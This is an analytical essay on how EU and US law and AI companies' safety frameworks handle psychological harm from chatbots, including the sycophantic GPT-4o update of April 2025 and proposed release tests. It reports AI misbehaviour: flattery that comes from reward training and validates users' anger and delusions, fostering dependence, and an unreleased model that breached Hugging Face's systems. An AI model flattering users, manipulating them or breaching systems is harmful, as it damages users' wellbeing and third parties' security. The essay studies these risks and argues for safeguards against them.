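The EU's AI Act can keep a product off the market because of psychological harm. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if the techniques impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

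In its February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission lists psychological harm alongside physical and financial harm, and notes that it can accumulate over time without being immediately apparent. One example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent by imitating human speech and emotion. The Commission adds that this could lead to suicidal behaviour or to users harming other people, so even here dependence counts partly because of its possible consequences.

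The test for causation is much easier to meet than the one American courts use. An authority needs only a plausible link between the technique and the harm, and the harm need not have happened yet. For addiction-like behaviour, it doesn't matter how long the harm takes to appear. In the earlier example, where a chatbot raised the risk of depression by a fifth, that statistic could help an authority show that the chatbot is likely to cause harm, even though no individual user could win in court on it.

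Sycophancy could fall under the ban even if the company never intended it. According to the Commission, a system may learn manipulative techniques from human feedback, which is roughly how chatbots become sycophantic. But the ban does not apply if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the company has taken appropriate steps against likely harms. Companies could therefore argue that their chatbots' flattery is a side effect they are trying to reduce.

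The Commission tells authorities to consider how many people a harm affects, but also that the effects on individuals "should be always material and significant in each case". Read together, these mean that a large number of victims can make a serious harm worse but can't make a diffuse harm significant if its effect on each person is slight. Making a million users slightly withdrawn would therefore not qualify, though causing ten thousand cases of moderate depression probably would.

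Dan, who dropped his friends and talks to a chatbot for five hours a day, has a stronger case here than under the EU's product liability directive, which requires a medically recognised illness. Under the guidelines, psychological harm includes effects on emotional well-being, and long-lasting harm typically counts as significant. An authority would still have to identify a manipulative technique and a decision that Dan would not otherwise have made.

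A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. One of the Commission's examples is a game that uses unpredictable rewards to keep children playing, which can cause poor concentration, reduced cognitive capacities and social difficulties. The Commission accepts slow dependence, and even some epistemic harm, as grounds for banning a product that exploits children. Being lonely or recently bereaved does not by itself place an adult in any of the listed groups, so only the first ban would protect such a person.

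Nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will apply any of this, since the rules on enforcement took effect only in August 2026. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, illustrates these two bans with examples such as chatbots that promote self-harm, a toy that sets children risky challenges, and scams aimed at older people, but none of its examples is about dependence. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

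### Why most companion chatbots are not "high-risk"

Besides banning some practices, the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including some in hiring and policing. Companies may sell AI systems for these uses only if the systems meet safety requirements. One EU country asked whether therapy chatbots that don't count as medical devices should be on the list. The European Commission replied in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that most of these chatbots fit none of the listed uses, unless they are designed to recognise emotions. It reached a similar view on AI companions and decided to monitor both.

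The European Commission can add a use to the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses only if it falls within one of eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. This makes it hard to add uses that may cause psychological harm while the evidence of that harm is weak. For its review, the Commission analysed 3,791 incidents from a database that draws mostly on media reports, and journalists seldom report harms such as someone no longer seeing friends.

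The review found a more urgent gap in the bans, which did not cover AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. The EU has since banned these systems, with the prohibitions applying from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Much of the damage to someone in a fake nude is psychological, so the ban shows that EU lawmakers are willing to prohibit a product over this kind of harm when it has identifiable victims.

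### The EU's code for the most advanced models

The AI Act has further rules for the few companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which sets a condition for releasing a model. As CSET explains, a company must assess each systemic risk it has identified and keep reducing it until it is acceptable.

Whether these duties cover users' mental health depends on which risks the company identifies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires every company to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That description fits an election campaign better than it fits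 sycophancy, such as a chatbot agreeing with a user's suspicions about his colleagues.

The Code also mentions "public mental health" among the examples companies should draw on when looking for other risks. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company could argue that spirals of paranoia don't qualify, because GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, was enough to produce one in Dohnány and colleagues' simulation. That would be an odd defence, because it would exclude a harm on the grounds that weaker models can cause it too. Even if a company identifies mental health as a systemic risk, it sets its own standard for what is acceptable.

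The Code's rules on incidents cover mental harm much better. A company must report "serious harm to a person's health (mental and/or physical)" within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, or within 10 days for a death. This duty applies even if the company only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm, directly or indirectly. The EU could therefore require a report for a single case of psychosis like Chloe's, but California would not require one even for 10,000 such cases.

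A company still has to learn of a harm before it can report it. Under the Code, companies are supposed to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, which are more likely to mention a case of psychosis than a gradual loss of friends. Reporting a harm also doesn't by itself stop anyone from using the model.

### Laws on companion chatbots

In May 2025, New York made it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must refer the user to a crisis service. The company must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (no more than once a day) and at least every three hours during a long one. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

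*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), available in full in AGORA, lets the attorney general ask a court to halt violations, which can stop a product, and seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Over a year, those penalties could reach about $5.5 million, more than the maximum for a repeat violation of the RAISE Act. But a company meets the law's condition by having a protocol for "reasonable efforts", no matter how many of its users are harmed.

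The law protects adults as well as children, but only if they use a companion chatbot. A chatbot counts as one only if it remembers past interactions, asks emotional questions unprompted and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Products designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency are exempt. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is exempt, although many people discuss suicidal plans with it.

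The required measures may not help much. There is little evidence that referring people to a crisis line works, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice influenced people just as much when they believed it came from an AI as when they believed it came from a person. If Dan talks to an AI companion for five hours without a break, the company has to remind him twice that the companion isn't human, which he already knows. The company has no other legal duty towards him.

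California's SB 243, which has applied since January 2026, has similar requirements and also requires a special notice for minors and reports to the state, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. In the EU, companies have had to tell people since August 2026 that they are dealing with an AI, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026).

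Some proposals go beyond crises. In January 2026, a New York state senator introduced *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), a bill that would ban chatbot features considered unsafe for minors. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI that would require companies to assess how dependent users were becoming, intervene at signs of addiction, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Such rules would give a company a duty towards Dan, but the company would have to monitor his emotions closely to fulfil it.

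| Law | Harm that triggers duties | Who is protected | Main duties | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a listed kind | The public | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Only through the company's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Virtually the same | The public | Similar, with audits in Illinois | Only through the framework or for missing paperwork |
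| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Significant harm, including psychological harm, from manipulation or exploitation | Everyone, with a separate ban for some vulnerable groups | Keep the system off the market | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks the company identifies, including four fixed ones | The public | Reduce risks to an acceptable level; report serious incidents | Yes, by the company's own standard |
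| New York and California companion laws | Signs of suicide or self-harm | Companion users, with an extra notice for minors in California | Crisis protocol; reminders that it is an AI | Yes in New York, if there is no protocol |

### Comparing 50 deaths with depression

One way to compare the severity of psychological harm with that of the catastrophes in the American laws is to count lost years of healthy life. If 50 people die and each would otherwise have had 40 more healthy years, they lose 2,000 years in total.

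For illness, researchers use disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that compares illnesses, gives moderate depression a weight of about 0.4. A six-month episode therefore takes away 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 healthy years, and 10,000 episodes take away as many as the 50 deaths. Ten thousand people would be one in 90,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or about 0.001%.

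The legal threshold can be much lower than 2,000 years, because serious injuries count as well as deaths. If 51 people each lost two healthy years to an injury, the total would be 102 years, the same loss as only 510 depressive episodes.

There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. The weights come largely from surveys in which people read two short descriptions and choose which person is healthier. Someone can correctly judge that a depressed person is healthier than someone with a severe physical illness and still be wrong about who suffers more. The result also depends on how many healthy years each victim loses. If the victims are old and lose ten each, the 50 deaths equal 2,500 episodes. Some people reject comparing the two at all because death, unlike a six-month depression, is permanent.

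Even someone who accepts the weights could not use 10,000 episodes as a legal threshold, because no study could detect so small an increase. If 5% of ChatGPT's users would become depressed in a year anyway, that is 45 million people, and another 10,000 would mean a relative risk of 1.0002.

An effect large enough to detect would do much more harm than the statute's threshold of 50 deaths. Suppose that one user in 100 is a heavy user, and that heavy use raises the yearly rate of depression from 5% to 6%, which a large trial could detect. That would mean 90,000 extra episodes a year, or 18,000 lost years, nine times the loss from 50 deaths. A popular chatbot may therefore pass the threshold of harm before researchers can prove that it causes depression.

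### Is sudden mass death special?

Lawmakers may have been right to single out catastrophes, because the worst ones far exceed the threshold. If a model adds a one-in-1,000 chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people, each of whom loses 40 healthy years, the expected loss is 400,000 healthy years. A chatbot would have to cause 2 million six-month depressions, or about one for every 450 users, to match that. A low threshold also makes sense on this view, because a model that can help someone kill 50 people may be able to help them kill many more.

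Catastrophes are also harder to undo. A company that notices its users becoming depressed can change the chatbot the next week, but it can't recall a virus once it has been released. This is a strong reason to require stricter checks before release for biological weapons risks than for dependence. This reasoning holds only if someone is measuring the slower harm, though, and none of the American frontier AI laws requires that.

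The other explanation is that sudden death attracts more attention. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarises surveys showing that people rate a hazard as riskier, and want stricter regulation of it, when it fills them with dread, seems uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. These features predict ordinary people's ratings better than the number of deaths a year does. A pandemic has all of these features, while a chatbot that someone chooses to open every evening and enjoys has hardly any.

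The details of the laws give this explanation some support. SB 53 covers 60 people killed by a rogue AI but not 60 suicides in one night, so concern about mass death alone would not explain its scope. Lawmakers seem to have had particular disasters in mind. New York's law on AI companions requires a special response only to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, though a product that imitates a relationship could obviously cause dependence. Ease of detection may also explain this narrow requirement, because a chatbot can recognise "I want to die" more reliably than a slow withdrawal from friends.

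Slovic didn't think such reactions were simply mistakes. He pointed out that the accident at Three Mile Island had enormous social costs, although nobody died, because people took it as a sign that the technology was poorly understood. A death linked to a chatbot can be informative in the same way, since millions of people may be using the same design. But a law that requires only a crisis protocol doesn't regulate the rest of that design.

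Lawmakers could also defend the narrow frontier laws by saying that other laws cover everyday harms, and New York's Act states that its duties are in addition to any others. This defence is weak for psychological harm, because American tort law often gives people like Chloe and Dan no claim, and the general safety statutes may not cover their harm.

The special dangers of mass death therefore justify much of the difference between release gates for physical and psychological harms, but not the difference in reporting. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish risk assessments with each new model. Adding what they know about depression, delusions and dependence among their users would be a small burden compared with delaying a release. Lawmakers don't have to wait for perfect measurements, since the EU's Code already asks companies to report serious mental harm on the same deadline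 as serious physical injury.

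## Which harms can stop an AI company from releasing a model

The American frontier laws let each company decide what to promise about its releases, so a company's own safety framework largely determines which harms can stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three capabilities that can stop a release: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It doesn't list emotional dependence, delusions or sycophancy.

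OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training to create a known biological threat. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it opens up an unprecedented route to severe harm, and it then needs safeguards even during development. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides.

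OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires for release if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It has to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### Five criteria for a dangerous capability

OpenAI tracks a capability this closely only if the risk meets all of these criteria:

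- plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm
- measurable: tests of the capability can closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars
- net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021
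- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or it would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The table applies the criteria to three risks. OpenAI doesn't assess persuasion criterion by criterion and doesn't assess dependence at all, so the last two columns are debatable.

| Criterion | A novice makes a bioweapon | A campaign uses AI to persuade millions | Users gradually become dependent |
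|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, if persuasion leads to mass violence or economic damage | Yes, if dependence leads to illness or suicide in some users |
| Measurable | Yes | Partly, through experiments on attitudes | Partly; replies are easy to test, but effects on users take weeks to appear |
| Severe | Yes | Possibly | No, unless mental illness counts as grave injury |
| Net new | Yes | Probably, because of the scale and low cost | Doubtful, because people also become dependent on games and social media |
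| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Usually not | No |

Bioweapons meet every criterion. OpenAI can test whether a model helps with each of five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads.

Dependence is hard to measure with tests of this kind. To find out how much an attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools. But dependence involves no attacker. If it develops, it comes from how the model normally treats someone who wants to talk, so the most the model could do is irrelevant. Kirk and colleagues had to give about 2,000 people a chatbot for a month to see how attachment developed.

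The total harm from dependence could be large enough to count as severe, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm is based on deaths, grave injuries and dollars. Mild dependence therefore wouldn't qualify through lost healthy years, however many people it affected. If 2,000 people die and each loses 40 healthy years, the loss is 80,000 years. Assuming, as a guess, that dependence takes away 4% of a healthy year per person, 2 million dependent users would lose the same amount. They would make up about one in 450 of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users, or about one in 670, show heightened attachment in a given week, though attachment isn't the same as dependence.

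OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms. This division is sensible, because staff who had to write a full threat model for every harm would probably do a worse job on pathogens. But it protects users from the smaller harms only if someone elsewhere in the company can stop a release because of them.

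### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a risk. Under that version, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The highest rating for persuasion applied to a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks in version 2, dated 15 April 2025.

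OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit its framework's criteria, which cover only severe harm as OpenAI defines it, and that many of the problems need solutions across society. It now forbids customers to use its models for political campaigning or lobbying, looks for misuse after release, and supports laws and technical standards that help people trace where content came from. It also continues to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including effects on emotional well-being. OpenAI doesn't say what result would delay a model's release, so this research is a form of monitoring.

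Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion should at least have stayed on OpenAI's list of risks to research. The only technical reason he could find for excluding it was the requirement, proposed earlier by Meta, that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that a company has less need to prevent a harm in advance if people can deal with it after it starts. But people have to notice a harm and want it to stop before they can deal with it, and a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince them that nothing was wrong. The harm would then be irreversible in practice, even if the company could switch the model off at any time.

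Mowshowitz is mainly worried about models much more persuasive than those of 2025, but something milder happened that August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and users found its tone muted compared with the previous model's. They protested so strongly that OpenAI partly restored the old model within 24 hours, according to NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?*. This is weak evidence for his argument, because people also complain when a company withdraws a tool that simply works well for them. Still, if some users protested because they had grown attached to the old model, their attachment made it harder for OpenAI to withdraw it.

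OpenAI's criterion is whether a feasible remedy exists for the harm, which is different from whether the company can fix the product. A company can change a chatbot's tone overnight, but this only helps people the chatbot hasn't yet harmed. It doesn't restore the friendships of a man who stopped writing to his friends a year ago.

### Manipulation returns without a threshold

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to show how it complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, but the new document also covers harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code requires companies to assess.

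OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three tiers of increasing risk each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But it estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks, so it states no level at which manipulation would become unacceptable.

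OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for its own examples, which are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. An influence operation is a pattern across many accounts, so investigators can see it only once the accounts are active. But researchers can detect sycophancy before anyone uses a model, with a test like the one Cheng and colleagues ran on Reddit posts.

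Google DeepMind does have a threshold for models with powerful manipulative capabilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). The concern is that someone could misuse such a model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classifies this risk as misuse, along with weapons and cyberattacks.

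ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, reports that a Google model with a critical capability needs a safety case before general release. A safety case is an argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must approve it. If Google applies this rule as strictly to manipulation as to weapons, a test result on manipulation could stop a release. But Google DeepMind (2026) describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory. A newsletter review of the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

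Google's way of testing for manipulation could also be useful for psychological harm. Researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a group without AI, a group using a model that is explicitly steered, or a group using one that is steered less explicitly. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and observe what people do. The tests measure how well a model's manipulation works and how readily the model resorts to it. The second measure matters more for ordinary users, since a chatbot can flatter them without being instructed to. However, Google's threshold concerns people who misuse a model against others, and a companion chatbot may make its own user dependent without anyone misusing it.

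Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current approach includes risk reports and external review of them (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to approve the choice of reviewers. External review makes a company's claims about catastrophic risk more credible, but it does little for a user who is becoming dependent on Claude, because the policy doesn't class that as a catastrophic risk.

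### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ten days after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, it finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, all of which could hurt them. OpenAI withdrew the version within days and explained in unusual detail what had happened.

The problem began in training. OpenAI improves its chat models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown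 Law's *Tech Brief* collects other explanations from staff. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed a system message, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback.

Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests. Automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared the new version with the old one, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they were mostly concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy specifically. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work wasn't part of the release process.

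OpenAI then had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this flaw. OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval and then judged it partly by their approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well. Such a test also detects small changes in popularity far more reliably than small changes in a rare harm. If each version had 100,000 users and the share who gave a thumbs-up rose from 50% to 51%, that would be 1,000 more people, far more than chance would normally produce. If the share who showed signs of psychosis rose from 0.07% to 0.08%, the number would rise from 70 to 80, and chance could easily produce a difference of ten. Among 800 million users, the same increase would mean 80,000 more people with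 such signs each week.

The rollout started on Thursday, 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored use of the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system message to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The Preparedness Framework would not have caught the problem because it applies to an update only if the model might cross a capability threshold, and being more flattering doesn't make a model more capable. The ordinary safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested how models answered questions about suicide and health. It had newer tests for problems such as hallucination and deception, but had used them "more to track overall progress" than to block a launch.

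Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. In principle, this is the precaution that was missing in April. But OpenAI didn't say how much flattery would be too much or how many worried testers would be enough to block a launch, so outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps the promise.

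### When uncertainty counted in favour of caution

OpenAI reacted differently to an uncertain cyber risk in August 2026. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. There was also preliminary evidence that another unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It extended its monitoring of models at work, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. It decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical capabilities, and added monitoring on that basis. It did not announce that Astra met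 the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's general practice has been to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it can't rule that out, even without direct evidence. But it released an update to GPT-4o despite testers' doubts, which nobody could quantify.

Some of this difference is justified. A model that can break into well-protected systems without human help could do far more damage than a flattering chatbot, so OpenAI should act on a lower probability of harm. But the downsides of the precaution matter too, and delaying the GPT-4o update would have had very few. Users would have kept the previous version for another week or two while the company looked into the testers' doubts. Even a modest chance of moderate harm is a good reason for so minor a delay. The difference may also exist because OpenAI became more cautious in the 16 months between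 the two decisions.

OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework since at least August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the plans it announced that month, OpenAI addressed security, monitoring and alignment but didn't mention users' mental health.

### New tests for emotional reliance and mental health

By October 2025, OpenAI had tests for some of the behaviour it had missed in April. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, released it on 3 October, and published results later that month in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is a company's report on a model's safety tests.

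The tests put a model in difficult conversations, and another AI checks whether the model's replies break OpenAI's policies. One set of tests covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and another covers users who may have delusions, psychosis or mania.

| Test | Acceptable replies, August version | Acceptable replies, October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
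| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |

The August version failed almost three quarters of the tests on delusions, psychosis and mania. OpenAI chose the test cases because its existing models did poorly on them, so this figure doesn't show how often the model failed in real conversations.

That choice also makes the improvement look bigger than it probably was. Imagine two models that each mishandle 10% of conversations, but different ones. If testers use only the conversations that the old model mishandled, the old model scores 0% and the new one 100%, although neither is better overall. OpenAI's broader estimate was that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. The failures in the table fell by more, 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance, as one would expect if the selection of cases had exaggerated the gain. Even so, a 65% reduction would be a large improvement.

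The tests measure what the model writes, but someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day can become dependent on it even if each of its hundreds of replies is kind, accurate and within policy. The score for emotional reliance therefore doesn't show how many people came to rely on ChatGPT emotionally.

OpenAI doesn't say in the addendum whether a low score would block a release. A low score couldn't have blocked the August version, because the two new tests didn't exist when it launched. OpenAI ran them on that version later. Its launch tests therefore still didn't cover emotional reliance more than three months after the company admitted the gap.

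A simple pass mark could have done harm, though. If OpenAI had required 95% on the mental health test for any new release, it would have had to withhold the October version, and users would have kept the August version, which was much worse. A release requirement avoids this problem only if it is based on a comparison between the new model and the one it replaces, or if it also applies to models already in use.

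The October version also did slightly worse on a set of factual questions, where its rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. A company that refused to release any update that scored worse on any test would have blocked this one too, though most people would probably accept a few more factual errors in exchange for a chatbot that is much less likely to encourage a delusion.

### Is monitoring enough?

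Critics charge that AI companies measure psychological harm without letting the results stop a release. Frances (2026), a psychiatrist, thinks OpenAI released ChatGPT recklessly and that safety testing has mostly reacted to harm that had already happened. He wants every new model stress-tested before public release, and existing models tested too. OpenAI's own account of April 2025 supports the charge for that period. OpenAI later promised to block launches over behaviour, but that answers the charge only if it does so.

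OpenAI noticed the sycophancy and began to remove it within days, which is a good argument for relying on monitoring when users recognise a flaw quickly. The argument is much weaker for slow harms, because more people are harmed the longer a company takes to notice. If a flaw made one in 100,000 users dependent each day, a chatbot with 800 million daily users would make 8,000 more people dependent every day. That would affect 32,000 people if the company fixed the flaw after four days, and more than 1.4 million if it took six months. OpenAI's criteria exclude harms that are neither instantaneous nor irremediable, even though monitoring after release takes longest to catch slow harms.

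Slow harms take a long time to test for, and a month-long trial of every update before release would delay improvements like the one in October 2025. A company could reserve such trials for changes in personality, memory or warmth, which seem most likely to affect attachment.

A badly chosen release test could also make chatbots abandon people. A model that ends every conversation about suicide will never say anything harmful in one. Another model that keeps talking might help 300 people in 1,000 and say something harmful to ten. A test that counted only harmful replies would favour the first model, although some of the people it cut off would be in greater danger alone, where nobody can see how they are doing. This is a good objection to counting only harmful replies, and a company could answer it by also counting it as a failure when a model abandons a user.

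User choice is a principled reason to apply a less strict release standard to chatbot attachment than to pathogen risks, and it would hold even if the two harms were equally large. A pathogen kills people who never agreed to the risk, whereas an attachment to a chatbot mostly affects the person who chose it. Adults are free to choose friends who flatter them and hobbies that take up their evenings, and many would object if a company made its chatbot colder for their own good.

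Users' freedom to choose doesn't justify having no release gate for psychological harm, partly because the harm isn't always confined to the user. When a sycophantic chatbot convinces a man that he was right in a quarrel with his sister, she doesn't get an apology. People's choices are also an imperfect guide to what is good for them, since some participants in Kirk and colleagues' study kept wanting a chatbot they enjoyed less and less. Nor did users choose OpenAI's April update. The company expected it to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so people who had come to trust one chatbot found themselves talking to a more flattering one. A company that took choice seriously would tell users about such changes and let them pick a less warm version. It would still need to test what warmth does to people so that it could tell them what they were choosing.

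Companies also have a financial interest in this argument. Friendliness increases engagement and revenue, as NYU Stern notes, so leaving attachment to users' choice also protects a company's income. The argument could still be right, but this interest is a reason for someone other than the company to decide how much attachment is acceptable.

Companies have sometimes acted drastically against psychological harm without a formal rule requiring it. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025 and new procedures for conversations about self-harm. Character.AI went further and barred everyone under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters, although this probably drove away some of its keenest users. Its willingness to do so suggests that it does not ignore psychological harm.

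But the ban came a year after Megan Garcia sued, and by then some of the children had grown attached to the characters. If Character.AI had tested its characters on teenagers before launch, it might have been able to choose a milder measure, such as less affectionate characters or a daily time limit, before any children became attached.

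## How a release test for diffuse psychological harm could work

AI companies already try updates on a small share of users before releasing them to everyone. OpenAI did this with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it compared how much people liked the old and new versions. A release test for psychological harm could use the same method to compare how people fare. The company would choose which outcomes to measure, test the new version on simulated users, then give it to a random share of real users and compare them with the rest. It would stop the rollout if the difference passed a limit set in advance, and keep monitoring outcomes after a full release.

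### Choosing the outcomes

The company needs to measure at least one outcome for each kind of harm, because a chatbot could make people dependent without making anyone psychotic. For acute harm, it could use the share of users who show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning in a given week, which OpenAI already estimates. For dependence, it would need a survey that asks about time spent with friends and failed attempts to use the chatbot less. For epistemic harm, it could ask people to judge a dispute or solve a problem without the chatbot's help.

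In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues suggest measures for people who may be drifting into a delusion. After a short conversation, researchers would ask how certain the person feels, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to keep talking. Researchers would also find out how the person slept that night. A transcript can't replace these questions, because two people can write much the same thing in very different states of mind, and the psychiatric patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

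The list should also include benefits, so that the test doesn't reward a chatbot for abandoning users. Morrin and colleagues point out that psychotherapy patients whose treatment ends prematurely tend to do worse, and that people who contact crisis lines often improve during the conversation. These findings are a good reason to follow up the people a chatbot refuses, though they don't prove that an abrupt refusal hurts anyone.

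Testing many outcomes makes a false alarm more likely. If a company checks eight unrelated outcomes and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 34%. It is better to name two or three main outcomes in advance and treat any other result as a lead for later research.

The company also has to decide how large an increase would stop the release. No study can settle this, because it depends on how much harm people will accept for a better chatbot. The most likely mistake at this stage is to choose the outcomes that are easiest to count. Software can search chats for signs of psychosis, but measuring dependence requires surveys, which annoy users and take weeks, so a company would be most tempted to drop dependence.

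### Testing before release

Simulated conversations are cheap to run and put nobody at risk, but most existing tests are too short. According to Morrin and colleagues, harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, while tests mostly grade the last reply in a conversation of one or a few turns. Newer tests tend to use five turns, and one designed for psychosis uses twelve. Morrin and colleagues compare grading only the output to running an alcohol programme only for people who are visibly jaundiced.

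The length of a test conversation can change the result. In OpenAI's 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation went on, while the October version stayed more stable. A five-turn test would probably have made the two versions look more alike.

Longer simulations need a realistic course of illness, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues took from clinical staging models of how a condition usually develops. Their simulated users with psychosis move through four stages. The risk of going on to a psychotic disorder is about 6% for people at the first stage, which involves symptoms such as withdrawal, and 49% for those at the fourth. Some chatbots made matters worse in more than 70% of particular high-risk scenarios, compared with an average of 37% across all scenarios. A company should therefore set limits for the worst scenarios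 as well as for the average.

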